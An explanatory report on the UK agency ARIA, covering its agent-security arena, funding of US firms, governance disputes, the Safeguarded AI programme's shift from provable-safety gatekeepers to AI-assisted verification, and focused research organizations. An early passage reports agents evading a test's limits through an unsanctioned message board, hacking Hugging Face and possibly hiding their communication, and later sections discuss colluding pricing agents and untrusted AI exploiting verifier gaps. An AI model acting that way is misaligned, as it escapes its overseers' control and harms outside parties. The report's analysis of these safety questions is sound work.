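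ARIA wants the arena to score agents on both task performance and security. That should expose a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent. The scoring might miss two pricing agents that settle on a high price, because both would be doing their jobs well and nobody would have broken into either. To catch this, the designers would also have to score the effect on customers.

Secure coordination can also help AI agents act against their operators' wishes. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Better tools for private communication between agents could make such behavior harder to notice, unless the people responsible for the agents can still inspect their messages.

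ARIA told applicants that Scaling Trust is "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals that focused too much on safety would be at a disadvantage. It pointed them to Safeguarded AI instead. A team that studies how agents go wrong together might therefore fit neither programme, even though both are in the same opportunity space. ARIA has chosen a first group of teams for the tools and research tracks, but the main test of their work can't happen until the arena opens.

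### Awards to American companies

ARIA publishes the names of the organizations it funds. Amin and Wichers used those records in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, a 2026 joint investigation by the news site Democracy for Sale and the Guardian. ARIA had allocated about £400 million in two years, of which £52 million, or 13%, went to 12 companies. Nine were in the United States, and the other three had American headquarters and very new British arms.

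The biggest award they describe was £10.9 million to Pillar VC, an American venture capital firm, for fellowships for AI researchers. Pillar had registered its British subsidiary one day earlier. Rain Neuromorphics, a company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, received almost £9 million to develop energy-efficient AI. The reporters could not establish whether it was still trading, and ARIA has closed one of its two contracts. Another investor, Fifty Years, received £7 million for a course that teaches scientists to start companies. With 50 students on each course and two courses a year for three years, that comes to about £23,000 per place.

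Onwurah said it was unclear how paying American investors and technology companies met ARIA's legal duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams. It said it funds foreign organizations to bring scientific skills to Britain, under contracts that make sure the benefits return to the UK.

The two sides' figures are compatible. If 13% of the money went to American companies, well over 80% could still have gone to teams in Britain. The two sides disagree about what to count, because an American company's new London office can be a UK-based team even though the profits from its work may go elsewhere.

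It is also not suspicious in itself for a company to register in Britain just before it signs. Normal Computing, which received £6 million, said that a British operation was a condition of its funding. Motif Neurotech said that more than half of its £5 million award pays for work by a British start-up. These are the companies' own accounts, and some of the numbers are hard to interpret. Fifty Years said that it spends over £5 million a year on British staff and has a British team of 12. If both figures describe the same people, the spending averages more than £400,000 per person.

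ARIA normally takes no shares or intellectual property rights in the companies it funds. Amin and Wichers understand that it requires a royalty on inventions that companies commercialize abroad, but could not find out how this works in practice. Critics also want other public funders to take more stakes in the companies they support. In the Public Accounts Committee's *UK could be left on sidelines of global tech race*, MPs urged UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, to do so.

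Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked Fisher at a House of Lords committee hearing on September 8, 2026, why most activation partners were American. He said Britain's problem was less a lack of investors than a failure to commercialize discoveries at home, and he feared that activation partners would become "acquisition partners." Fisher replied that these investors know how to build companies and must spend all the money in the UK, and that a company's survival matters more than where its investment comes from. She added that keeping companies in Britain was not only ARIA's job.

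Drayson asked about ownership, but Fisher's answer was about survival. A contract can require an investor to spend ARIA's grant in Britain, but it is much harder to stop a successful start-up from moving to California five years later. The risk matters less for open-source alignment tools, which British users could keep using even if the developers moved abroad.

The money is also unevenly spread within Britain. At the 2025 hearing, an MP pointed out that more than half went to London and the south-east, while the West Midlands got 0.8%. Gur said directors were now touring the regions when they designed programmes. A year later, Fisher admitted, "we are not where we want to be." UKRI has a similar imbalance, and half its funding goes to London, the south-east and the east of England.

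### Oversight without a veto

On a grant panel, several people have to agree before a project is funded, and none of them answers for the decision alone. At ARIA, one person makes the decision and answers for it. Gur told MPs that if he and the 16 directors sat around a table, one of them could explain the reason for any project, and he himself could defend it. This makes it easy to know whom to ask. But nobody outside this small group has a chance to stop a mistake, and the person who knows the reasons for a project leaves after a few years.

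Some projects in ARIA's programme on cooling the climate involve outdoor experiments, and the ETC Group, a campaign organization, accuses ARIA of violating international agreements by funding research on blocking sunlight. ARIA set up an outside committee of international experts for the programme. Its members saw every proposal that ARIA planned to fund and advised the chief executive. They can voice their concerns publicly at any time without permission, but they can't stop a project. Gur defended the lack of a veto by arguing that a committee with one would approve only what its most cautious members could accept.

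His argument is consistent with the purpose of the ARPA model, but it makes openness more important, because critics who can only speak up need to know what is happening. ARIA, unlike DARPA, is exempt from freedom-of-information law. Clifford argued that answering requests would burden a small agency and that ARIA already publishes more than most. It published proposals and contracts from the climate programme, and its public list of awards made the investigation into American companies possible. Democracy for Sale won a legal ruling that ARIA must answer requests for environmental information, but ARIA still decides what other information to release.

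The rules on conflicts of interest were incomplete when the committee examined them. Directors could not fund anything in which they appeared to have a financial interest. But when Malthouse asked what would stop a director from leaving for a company they had funded with £10 million, Gur said the policy was still in development. He hoped to have it ready for the next board meeting and did not expect any director to leave for at least 18 months.

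The first public conflict involved the chair. Officials learned on July 31, 2026 that Clifford planned to take a job at the AI company Anthropic. They decided he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit the company and did not pass on confidential information. Anthropic announced the appointment on September 2. Two days later Onwurah, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called it a lobbying role that created "a clear conflict of interest" with a body whose research is often about AI. Clifford resigned on September 6, saying he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work. Onwurah still said that "questions remain," according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

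Nobody has shown that Clifford misused his position, and ARIA's board does not choose projects. Still, the arrangement, which officials had accepted privately, lasted only four days after it became public. McDonald (2026), the science minister, agreed that Clifford could stay until November 6 while the government looks for a successor. Until then, ARIA may not agree to any partnership with Anthropic, and it must report to the department every two weeks on how it is applying the restrictions.

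Parliamentary hearings have provided much of the other public scrutiny. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned ARIA's leaders in November 2024 and again in September 2026, when Fisher said the agency "still has to prove its existence." But each hearing lasts only a morning, and witnesses choose their own examples. As early signs of success, Gur cited new capabilities, new research communities, people moving to Britain and investment, including about seven start-ups, but he had no comparison group.

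No one yet seems to have independently evaluated whether ARIA's programmes work. Clifford said that ARIA should run a programme only if its success alone would justify the whole agency. Successes on that scale are rare, so waiting for one would not show whether the programmes work. An evaluator could learn more, and sooner, by comparing directors' choices with reviewers' scores, as Goldstein and Kearney did for ARPA-E, but would need ARIA's consent to see the internal records.

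## Safeguarded AI and its change of course

Safeguarded AI is ARIA's £59 million attempt to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that, at the launch, ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Less than two years later, ARIA cancelled the plan's biggest award because Dalrymple expected AI companies to build much of what it was meant to fund.

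### Proof before action

Developers mostly check AI systems by giving them a set of prompts and counting the unsafe answers, or by asking skilled users to provoke them into misbehaving. Dalrymple (2024) objected in the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that such tests cover only what the testers thought to try. If a system passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, and even that limit assumes that later users resemble the testers. In practice, users write prompts that nobody tested, or build the model into software that calls it thousands of times.

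Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that would cover every situation experts consider plausible. With help from AI, the experts would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, including what they are unsure about. They would also specify which outcomes they can accept. Before an AI system could act, a verifier would have to confirm a proof that the action meets this specification in every case the model allows. Dalrymple called this safeguard a gatekeeper.

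Suppose a town's power stations will supply 48 megawatt-hours of electricity in the next hour, including 2 from a wind farm, and a battery holds another 10. The town will need between 46 and 54. An AI system that trades electricity proposes to sell 3 from the battery. That would leave 55, enough to meet the highest demand. But if the wind farm's cable failed, only 53 would be left, and the town might have a blackout.

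Suppose the specification allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI causes a blackout. Some engineers put the chance that the cable fails in any given hour at 1 in 2,000, others at 1 in 200. The verifier has to allow for the higher estimate, so it rejects the sale. If the AI proposes to sell 2 instead, the town has 54 even without the wind farm, so the verifier accepts.

The specification must also define which blackouts are the AI's fault. Dalrymple's example counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. In the town, a blackout after the larger sale could count, because a full battery would have covered the loss of the wind farm.

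Here the proof takes two lines of arithmetic. For a national grid controlled by a neural network, finding a proof could be extremely hard. Dalrymple proposed leaving the search to a powerful AI model that nobody needs to trust. The model would produce a certificate, meaning evidence that a small, verified program can check. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku.

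The proof holds only as long as the model describes the real town. Dalrymple therefore wanted software to detect surprises, such as demand of 56, while the system ran. He also wanted a simpler backup controller to take over whenever the verifier could not approve the main controller's plan.

### A plan built around one large team

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas (TAs), each designed to prove a different group of skeptics wrong. TA1 was aimed at people who think nobody can define safety in the real world precisely enough for a proof, TA2 at those who think provably safe AI would perform too badly to compete, and TA3 at those who think companies would ignore it anyway.

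TA1, then called Scaffolding, was to produce the languages and software for writing models, specifications and certificates. Its theory strand alone drew on category theory (the mathematics of how structures combine), probability, logic and dynamical systems. The teams ARIA lists for it include Alessandro Abate's at Oxford, which works on certifying AI agents, and a project by David Corfield on the philosophy of applied category theory. ARIA wanted the theorists to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. Dalrymple planned to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work, which ordinary grants rarely reward.

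Other TA1 teams would turn the theory into a software platform and design ways for people to use it. Innovate UK Business Connect put the budget for both at £14.2 million, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. Dalrymple planned to fund two to four social science teams for the last strand, on how people should agree on specifications and acceptable risks.

TA3 teams would apply the results to particular industries. Dalrymple had planned to recruit them last but moved their funding call earlier after readers of the thesis urged him to learn what users needed. ARIA offered £5.4 million for a first phase and planned £8.4 million for a second. Nine teams joined, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another came from the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people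 in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

One organization was to do nearly all the machine learning and receive £18 million, or 31% of the programme's budget. Its researchers would adapt existing AI models to turn experts' knowledge into formal models, reason about those models, verify plans and train safe controllers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals, required the organization to be a British nonprofit with excellent computer security and a board committed to the public interest. Universities and companies could not host the work, but they could set up separate nonprofits to do so. ARIA was worried about misuse, since a system that can plan how to run a power grid safely might also help someone bring it down.

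The plan made the teams depend closely on one another. Under the 2025 timetable, the theorists would hand over their finished definition in September 2026, and the software teams would complete the platform about a year later. The £18 million organization would then take over maintaining the code. Application teams would deliver products or real pilot projects by the end of 2027.

Dalrymple also hoped to change relations between the governments and companies that compete over AI. In a simplified game-theory model, he assumed that people expect AI with safety guarantees to take 30 years to develop and to earn 3% as much profit as unrestricted AI. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, he argued, rivals could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with guarantees. Each would still need to trust the others to keep the agreement. All these figures are assumptions,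 and a demonstration on one power grid would be weak evidence for any of them.

### Stopping the £18 million competition

In April 2025 ARIA offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to prepare bids for the £18 million over 3.5 months. Other teams could bid without that money. A full bid would run to 30–50 pages and cover both the research and the organization's design. Bidders also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million, conditional on ARIA making the award. They could ask for meetings with Dalrymple and the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director.

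ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before bids were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on November 28, Dalrymple says he told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose none of the bidders. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized that he could, and he quickly agreed. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, approved the decision on a call. The interview does not date the decision, but the April call for bids set a deadline of October 1. Unless ARIA extended that deadline, applicants knew about the cancellation well before the public did.

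Dalrymple's reason was that general-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected when he designed the programme. He pointed to the last four or five leading models and to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. He now expected ordinary models to soon have many of the abilities he had wanted the new organization to develop.

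METR's chart covers a run of several models, which makes it better evidence than one impressive release, but it measures only work on software. The £18 million team would also have modelled physical systems and proved things about them, and progress on software does not guarantee progress there. Theorem-proving systems are more direct evidence. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, Ammann cites one from the Chinese company DeepSeek and another that reasons formally at the level of the mathematics Olympiad, though neither shows that a model can describe a power grid correctly.

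The call gave applicants only limited warning of the decision. ARIA had said that it might fund nobody, but only if no team gave it enough confidence, and it had not said that it might drop the goal. Yet it knew that AI progress could affect the work, because it asked bidders to predict how their results would compare with general improvements in AI, "assuming no slowdown."

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the £8.4 million second phase for TA3. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, rapid progress had disproved the idea that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. This undermined one purpose of the gatekeeper, because demonstrating a safer way for the public to use powerful AI would have less effect once anyone could use such AI through an ordinary chat service. ARIA let the nine teams finish their first phase and considered extensions for a few of them.

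### The second thesis

Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in early 2026, after almost three years as director, and became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as an example of a programme that can outlive its founder. The handover was an easy test of that claim, because Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began. According to ARIA, she had also founded an organization that brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists.

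In May 2026 Ammann published a thesis that starts from a different problem: AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. She wants formal verification to become fast and cheap enough to keep up. She says the programme changed direction because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on the gatekeeper had become less likely. The £18 million moved to TA1, which she renamed Tooling, and TA2 now refers to applications.

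Tooling still has four strands, each with a guiding question. The question for the theory strand is which systems people can describe formally. Real systems mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, but existing mathematical languages usually suit only some of these. Ammann wants a common foundation for all of them and compares it to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for the databases most organizations use.

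The infrastructure strand is about storing and checking very large numbers of formal models and proofs. Existing proof software was built for people, but Ammann wants a database that many AI agents can work in at once and that can reject claims without a valid proof. The database would also store certificates. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number that keeps falling as the system returns to normal, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. AI can search for such a function, and the checker can then confirm that the number falls.

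The third strand is about helping human reviewers. If AI agents write the proofs and a reliable program checks them, the most dangerous remaining mistakes are in the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants tools that direct reviewers to these mistakes, for example by showing them something harmful that a specification would allow. A doctor shown such an example might spot a wrong dose in an insulin pump's specification.

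The social-science strand covers whose preferences the specifications reflect, and is the closest ARIA's AI programmes come to the preferences problem. When a grid runs short of power, for example, somebody has to decide whether homes or factories lose it first. Ammann is interested in ways for the people affected to discuss such choices, and in mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences when information about them is incomplete. The strand also covers how a regulator can know that a proof concerns the actual product, how a company can show that a proof is valid without revealing secrets, and which institutions should oversee the technology.

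Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application. Dalrymple had already suggested proving a firewall correct to protect power, water and air-traffic systems that communicate over the internet. HACMS had shown that verified software could withstand attack, and AI might now make the proofs take much less work, but it might also help attackers. ARIA's call for proposals cites a flaw in one of the world's most secure operating systems that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

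*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA's perspective, describes a £20 million competition in which teams work in eight-week sprints so they can raise their targets as AI improves. "Blue teams" build and verify software, and a "red team" attacks it. Innovate UK Business Connect says no organization may do both. HACMS separated its builders from its attackers in the same way.

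ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, an average of £2.75 million each. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA also opened a rolling competition, with a first cutoff of October 31, 2026 and decisions due on November 30. Innovate UK Business Connect lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million per blue team. ARIA has announced no cybersecurity awards beyond the eight projects and has published no red-team results for them.

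The earlier work has produced more mathematics and groundwork than finished tools. Ammann cites an April 2026 paper on how to combine Lyapunov functions, by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead theory projects. Such results could help engineers build a proof about a whole grid from proofs about its parts. ARIA marks at least seven of the theory projects as closed, which may mean only that they finished on schedule. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the theory works in practice, because the platform that would use it was not due until 2027.

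The published budgets add up to more than the programme's £59 million. The £14.2 million for the platform and interfaces, the transferred £18 million, the £22 million for cybersecurity, the £5.4 million for the first TA3 phase and the £1 million for preparing bids come to £60.6 million, without the theorists or social scientists. ARIA must have spent less than it planned on something, counted some money twice or increased the programme's budget.

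Ammann does not know how quickly AI-assisted proof will spread beyond cybersecurity, or whether this will justify another call in 2027. She also has not settled who will maintain the open-source tools after the programme ends. The £18 million organization was supposed to do this under the original plan, so cancelling its award left the tools without a planned maintainer.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

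One objection to the original plan is that a proof about a model is only as reliable as the model. If the engineers forget that a heatwave can reduce output from several power stations at once, the verifier will approve plans that cause a blackout. To address this, Dalrymple proposed stating uncertainty as a range, having people audit the model, and monitoring the system for surprises while it runs. These measures help, but each has limits. In the town above, if the engineers allowed for demand of up to 60, the verifier would have to reject even the smallest sale. And a monitor can't prevent the blackout if it detects the heatwave only after the power fails.

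A powerful AI could make errors in the mathematical model more dangerous, because it searches through many plans for the one that scores best. Some plans will score well only because of an error in the model or a loophole in the specification, and a thorough search is more likely to find them. ARIA's 2025 call required the untrusted AI to be securely isolated and described certificates that show a solution is unique as well as correct. Presumably, uniqueness would stop the AI from choosing among several acceptable plans for reasons of its own. It would not help if the one approved plan exploited an error that everybody had missed.

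Another objection is that nobody can write down everything that counts as harm. Dalrymple's thesis avoids much of this problem by limiting the approach to tasks where the science is well established, the relevant quantities are measurable and the outcome is not too sensitive to small changes. Grid balancing may qualify. A general chatbot that gives advice on health, money and relationships does not, because its effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. The gatekeeper was therefore a proposal to use many narrow AI systems with guarantees, not a way to make such a chatbot safe, and companies would have to choose those systems over the chatbot.

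The proofs may also be too hard to find. Neural networks can have billions of parameters, and nobody can check every situation they might face. Dalrymple proposed verifying smaller controllers, which are easier to check, and using the largest models only to help build them. Alternatively, the verifier could check each action just before it happens. This is a good reply in principle, but the programme has not shown that it works for something as large as a grid. Dalrymple had also relaxed the standard of proof in a revision of the 2024 thesis. It allowed methods that are guaranteed to reach the right answer only with unlimited computing time, so any single answer might still be wrong.

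Cybersecurity avoids the hardest of these objections. A proof about a firewall concerns the code that will run, so no one has to predict the weather or electricity demand. Most of the code contains no neural network. It is also much easier to agree that strangers should not be able to take over a computer than to agree on who should lose power first. As in HACMS, the proofs will still rest on assumptions about hardware and other software, and independent attackers won't find every gap in a specification.

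The narrower scope does less for alignment. A verified firewall makes attacks by criminals or rogue AI agents harder, but it does not make any AI system act as its developers intend. The project on containing agents comes closer to addressing alignment, since it may limit what a badly behaved agent can do. The programme set out to offer another route to safe AI, but it now relies partly on other people's alignment work. Ammann says its gains from AI depend on how aligned and reliable the models are, and she lists as an open question whether they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

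The social scientists also lose their best test case. In an electricity shortage, they would have had to reconcile the different interests of homes, factories and hospitals. Security software involves fewer such conflicts, so the programme may end without anyone having tried their methods on a hard case. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, but little time remains before the end of 2027.

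### What the change cost and saved

Few funders could have dropped nearly a third of a programme's budget so quickly. A grant panel that had already announced the competition would probably have felt bound to finish it. Dalrymple stopped before spending the £18 million, whereas Elliott, at DARPA, had already paid for the software that a language model largely replaced. Dalrymple also gave up the central part of his own design, which is harder than cutting someone else's project.

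It is harder to say whether he was right, since nobody can know what the £18 million team would have achieved. The cybersecurity projects offer a partial test. If their teams can verify large, important systems with AI models that anyone can buy, the specialized machine learning was probably unnecessary. If they get stuck on problems the cancelled team was meant to solve, ARIA will have no team for those problems and little time to create one. The cybersecurity teams also need continued access to good models, and a company worried about cyberattacks might restrict the ones they want.

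The decision also ended an experiment in governance. ARIA had wanted a secure nonprofit to develop these abilities because they could be dangerous in the wrong hands. It now expects AI companies to develop them, and Dalrymple hopes they will train their models with the programme's open-source tools. A careful nonprofit could not have prevented misuse if the companies would have developed these abilities anyway, but it might have shown how to govern such research. None of the new technical areas replaces that part of the plan.

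Bidders mostly lost time. Five funded teams of one or two people each would have spent 17 to 35 person-months on their bids. ARIA paid for that work, but not for the work of bidders outside the five, and other funders had spent time considering pledges that never went ahead. All this time was worth far less than £18 million, but a late cancellation also makes researchers less likely to believe the next offer.

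ARIA could have reduced the work bidders wasted on proposals while staying free to change course. Dalrymple said that models had exceeded his expectations for 12 months, so some of the evidence existed before the full competition opened in June 2025. ARIA could have stated in the call how much AI progress, measured by METR or by a test of its own, would lead it to cancel. Bidders could then have followed the same figures as Dalrymple and decided for themselves when to stop writing.

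## Focused research organizations: design, cost and results

ARIA decided not to fund the nonprofit that would have done most of the machine learning for one programme. Like that nonprofit, a focused research organization (FRO) is a single team with one job, but it is usually not part of a programme.

The idea for focused research organizations (FROs) came from brain mapping. Researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to start projects that were too big for a university group and too unprofitable for a company. One of them, Sam Rodriques, ended his 2019 PhD thesis by arguing for a new structure "like a company, but nonprofit and dedicated to science" (MIT, 2025). His colleague Adam Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found similar gaps. An essay by the two helped attract the money to start Convergent Research.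 Marblestone and colleagues know of no other organization dedicated to creating FROs. As a result, most published information about FROs comes from Convergent or the FROs themselves.

### Finding a job for an FRO

Convergent holds workshops, interviews scientists and hires fellows to map the capabilities that whole fields lack. Marblestone and colleagues think that perhaps 100 to 200 such gaps would suit an FRO, though that number is very rough. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) reaches about 100 by assuming 20 important fields with a few gaps in each.

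Convergent then asks whether somebody else could fill the gap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, universities give researchers little reason to join medium-sized interdisciplinary teams or take on projects that may not produce papers, and companies have little reason to build something they must give away. In a December 2025 interview, the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone said a job probably isn't right for an FRO if it is too broad or if an existing institution could do it with more money. He tells founders to say exactly what they will build and why it would be far better than what exists, not just that they plan to investigate a question or set up a collaboration.

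Proof-checking software passes this test. Mathematicians win jobs and prizes for theorems, so few of them can spend years on a faster compiler without hurting their careers. A company would struggle to charge for a checker that people trust partly because anyone can inspect it. Convergent also suspected that better tools for mathematics would help the many sciences that depend on it.

The test requires Convergent, which exists to launch FROs, to guess what other people would do. Marblestone says Convergent has had all its FROs extensively peer reviewed. Reviewers can spot technical mistakes, but they may not know that another group is about to publish a similar method.

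### Hiring, money and milestones

Convergent sometimes identifies a research gap before it has a founder to work on it. It had already picked out protein measurement when Marblestone approached Nikolai Slavov, a bioengineering professor at Northeastern University, in 2020. McCarty reports in *How to Scale Proteomics* that planning and fundraising took a few years. Slavov and two researchers from his laboratory launched Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) in 2023. A DARPA manager can have contracts signed well under a year after a plan is approved, but only because the performers already exist.

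An FRO usually has a budget of $20–50 million. One with $35 million, 20 people and five years can spend $350,000 per person per year, including equipment. The same amount would pay for 23 AI Forge projects at $1.5 million each.

Marblestone and colleagues expected recruitment to be hard, because an FRO offers neither a permanent academic post nor shares in a start-up. They say it has gone well, except that big technology companies outbid FROs for some highly paid specialists. This would be a bigger problem for an FRO that needed machine learning researchers. Management turned out to be harder. Some founders struggled to make major decisions quickly or to release work before it was perfect, and Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience.

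Rodriques and Marblestone originally advised funders to provide five years' money at the start, then expect the FRO to close or spin out. This spares the team from writing grant applications, and raising more money midway has proved especially difficult. But a funder that has already paid for everything has given up its easiest way to stop a bad project. Convergent is therefore looking for ways to fund a team through its first few problems before anyone pays for a full FRO, much as a DARPA manager uses a seedling. Rodriques also now thinks three or seven years is fine if the work needs it.

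At first Convergent copied DARPA's milestones, setting numerical goals years ahead, but its teams could not predict their research that well. An FRO now has one ambitious long-term aim, a few points for deciding whether to continue, and short-term goals that it revises several times a year. Convergent sits on the FRO's board, where it can press for a new strategy or new leaders. This flexibility suits research, but it makes an FRO harder to judge from outside, because the team can drop a missed goal at the next revision.

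Each FRO plans early for what will happen to its work when it closes. A permanent foundation might maintain the software, a government might take over a dataset, or a company might sell the instrument. Each FRO also recruits a committee of experts to connect it with likely users. Marblestone and colleagues don't expect an FRO to bring its technology into general use within its lifetime, but they want it to at least show a field a new way of working.

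### One approach or several

An ARPA-style manager can stop funding one performer and continue with the others. An FRO is the only performer on its project, so if its approach fails, the funder has no other team to turn to, and closing the FRO means dismissing everyone who works there.

In the earlier DARPA example, six competing approaches each had a 20% chance of being viable, which gave a 74% chance that at least one was. An FRO that commits to one of them has a 20% chance, but it can improve on that by changing course. If an approach takes three years to finish and the first year shows whether it is viable, an FRO with a five-year term could abandon one approach after the first year and another after the second, and still have three years to finish a third. Its chance of success would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

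That assumes the same people can pursue all three approaches. A chemist hired to design molecular labels can't become an optical engineer in a few months, and a founder who built an organization around an idea may be especially reluctant to abandon it. The chance is therefore probably between 20% and 49%.

Competing teams are worth much less when scientists already know that an approach works and the hard part is building it well. If one team has a 90% chance of success, adding an independent team with the same chance raises the probability that at least one succeeds to 99%, at up to twice the cost. An FRO makes the most sense for this kind of job. An FRO also helps when the parts have to fit together, because its chemists and programmers work in the same building under the same manager.

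A funder can also use an FRO within a programme to work on a technical area for which no good team has applied. Convergent describes its work with ARIA as a way to "create a performer" for such a gap.

### Lean

Leonardo de Moura started the proof-checking language Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and he and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in 2023. Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) set out a five-year plan to make Lean easier to use, better at handling large projects and better at finding proofs automatically, and to make the project self-sustaining. The announcement names three philanthropic funders, the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin, but gives no amounts. A later Lean FRO presentation also lists Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, who provided new money in July 2025. It shows a staff of about 20, and a software team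 of that size probably costs several million dollars a year.

Lean has far more outside users than the other two FROs described here. Several mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal use and promote it. A Google DeepMind system used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the company Harmonic used it to reach gold-medal standard in 2025. AI models can easily write proofs that look convincing but are wrong. Lean rejects these automatically, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts without paying mathematicians to check them.

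The FRO deserves only part of the credit for this. Lean was ten years old when the FRO began, and volunteers had already built Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. MIT's article overstates the FRO's role by saying that it released the language in 2024. DeepMind might well have used Lean without the FRO, though perhaps with more trouble.

The FRO's published plans are a better guide to what its staff achieved. In its plan for August 2025 to July 2026, the Lean FRO promised a tool that formats code automatically, a compiler improvement called stack allocation, and a release candidate for version 1.0 of the standard library. The plan for September 2026 to February 2027 still lists the formatter as work to ship. Under that plan, programmers will start on the compiler changes, including stack allocation, only at the beginning of 2027, and the basic parts of the library should move "close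 to stabilization." The FRO did deliver other promised work. Its publishing tool now produces both web pages and PDFs, and outside users are testing a version of Lean that runs in a browser.

The Lean FRO's late formatter is the clearest example of a missed goal at any of the three FROs, though it is a minor failure of a kind common in software projects. The delay is visible only because the Lean FRO leaves its old plans online. The team has now switched from yearly to six-month plans because its field is changing too quickly.

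AI has already changed what the team builds. Much of the use of two of its automatic proof tools now comes from AI-generated proofs. Users keep asking for a debugger, but the FRO has decided not to invest in one for now because AI agents are getting better at finding and fixing bugs. In its Hex project, staff write specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write the programs and prove them correct. Ammann wants Safeguarded AI's tools to make this way of working routine on a larger scale.

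Flaws in a proof checker matter more when AI agents write most of the proofs, because the agents may find a flaw by accident while searching for something that passes. The Lean FRO plans a simple command that rechecks a proof with several independently written kernels (the small programs that decide whether a proof is valid), so a false proof would have to pass all of them.

The five-year term runs until mid-2028. The Lean FRO's second-year plan proposed turning the organization into a foundation like those behind the programming language Rust and the operating system Linux. Both foundations rely heavily on companies that use the software. AI companies now use Lean too, but they may not pay for its upkeep.

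### E11 Bio

E11 Bio was one of the first two FROs, launched in 2021. Andrew Payne, another former student from Boyden's laboratory, leads it. He wants to cut the cost of mapping the connections between brain cells by a factor of 100. Much of that cost comes from proofreading. Nerve fibers are so thin and tightly packed that tracing software often jumps from one cell to its neighbor, and people have to correct the errors by hand.

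E11's method, called PRISM, combines chemistry, genetics, microscopy and machine learning. Researchers swell the brain tissue so that a light microscope can show finer detail. They also give the cells different combinations of proteins, which act as barcodes and show up as different colors in the images. If each cell randomly has or lacks each of ten proteins, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible barcodes, and two neighboring cells have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing one. Real labels are less evenly spread and harder to read, but the same principle applies. If the barcode changes halfway along a fiber, the software tracing it has probably made a mistake.

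According to MIT, by June 2025 E11 had used PRISM to map part of a mouse's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. E11 planned to release the data and the tool to all researchers within months. In the December 2025 interview, Marblestone said only that the new methods "could help" make maps of whole mammalian brains affordable. The hundredfold saving is therefore still a target. Neither account gives a measured cost per cell or names an outside laboratory that uses the method.

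E11's budget is also missing from these accounts. If it was funded for five years, its first term would end in 2026, making it one of the first FROs that must find a permanent home. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that a larger brain-mapping project could adopt technology of this kind. That could be a good outcome, but E11's success would then depend on whether someone else pays for the larger project.

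### Parallel Squared and the 27-fold claim

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) aims to make measuring the proteins in single cells 100 times cheaper and more accurate. Convergent Research's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute* names Eric and Wendy Schmidt and Ken Griffin as PTI's funders but gives no amounts. By 2025 PTI had 22 staff, including biochemists, organic chemists and computational biologists.

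A mass spectrometer, the usual instrument for identifying proteins, works by measuring the masses of their fragments. Normally, a batch of samples takes 30 to 60 minutes to pass through the machine before the next can start. PTI speeds this up in two ways. It labels the proteins in each sample with a chemical tag of slightly different mass, so that the machine can measure several samples mixed together and software can separate the results. It also starts several batches a few minutes apart and lets them overlap, a method called timePlex.

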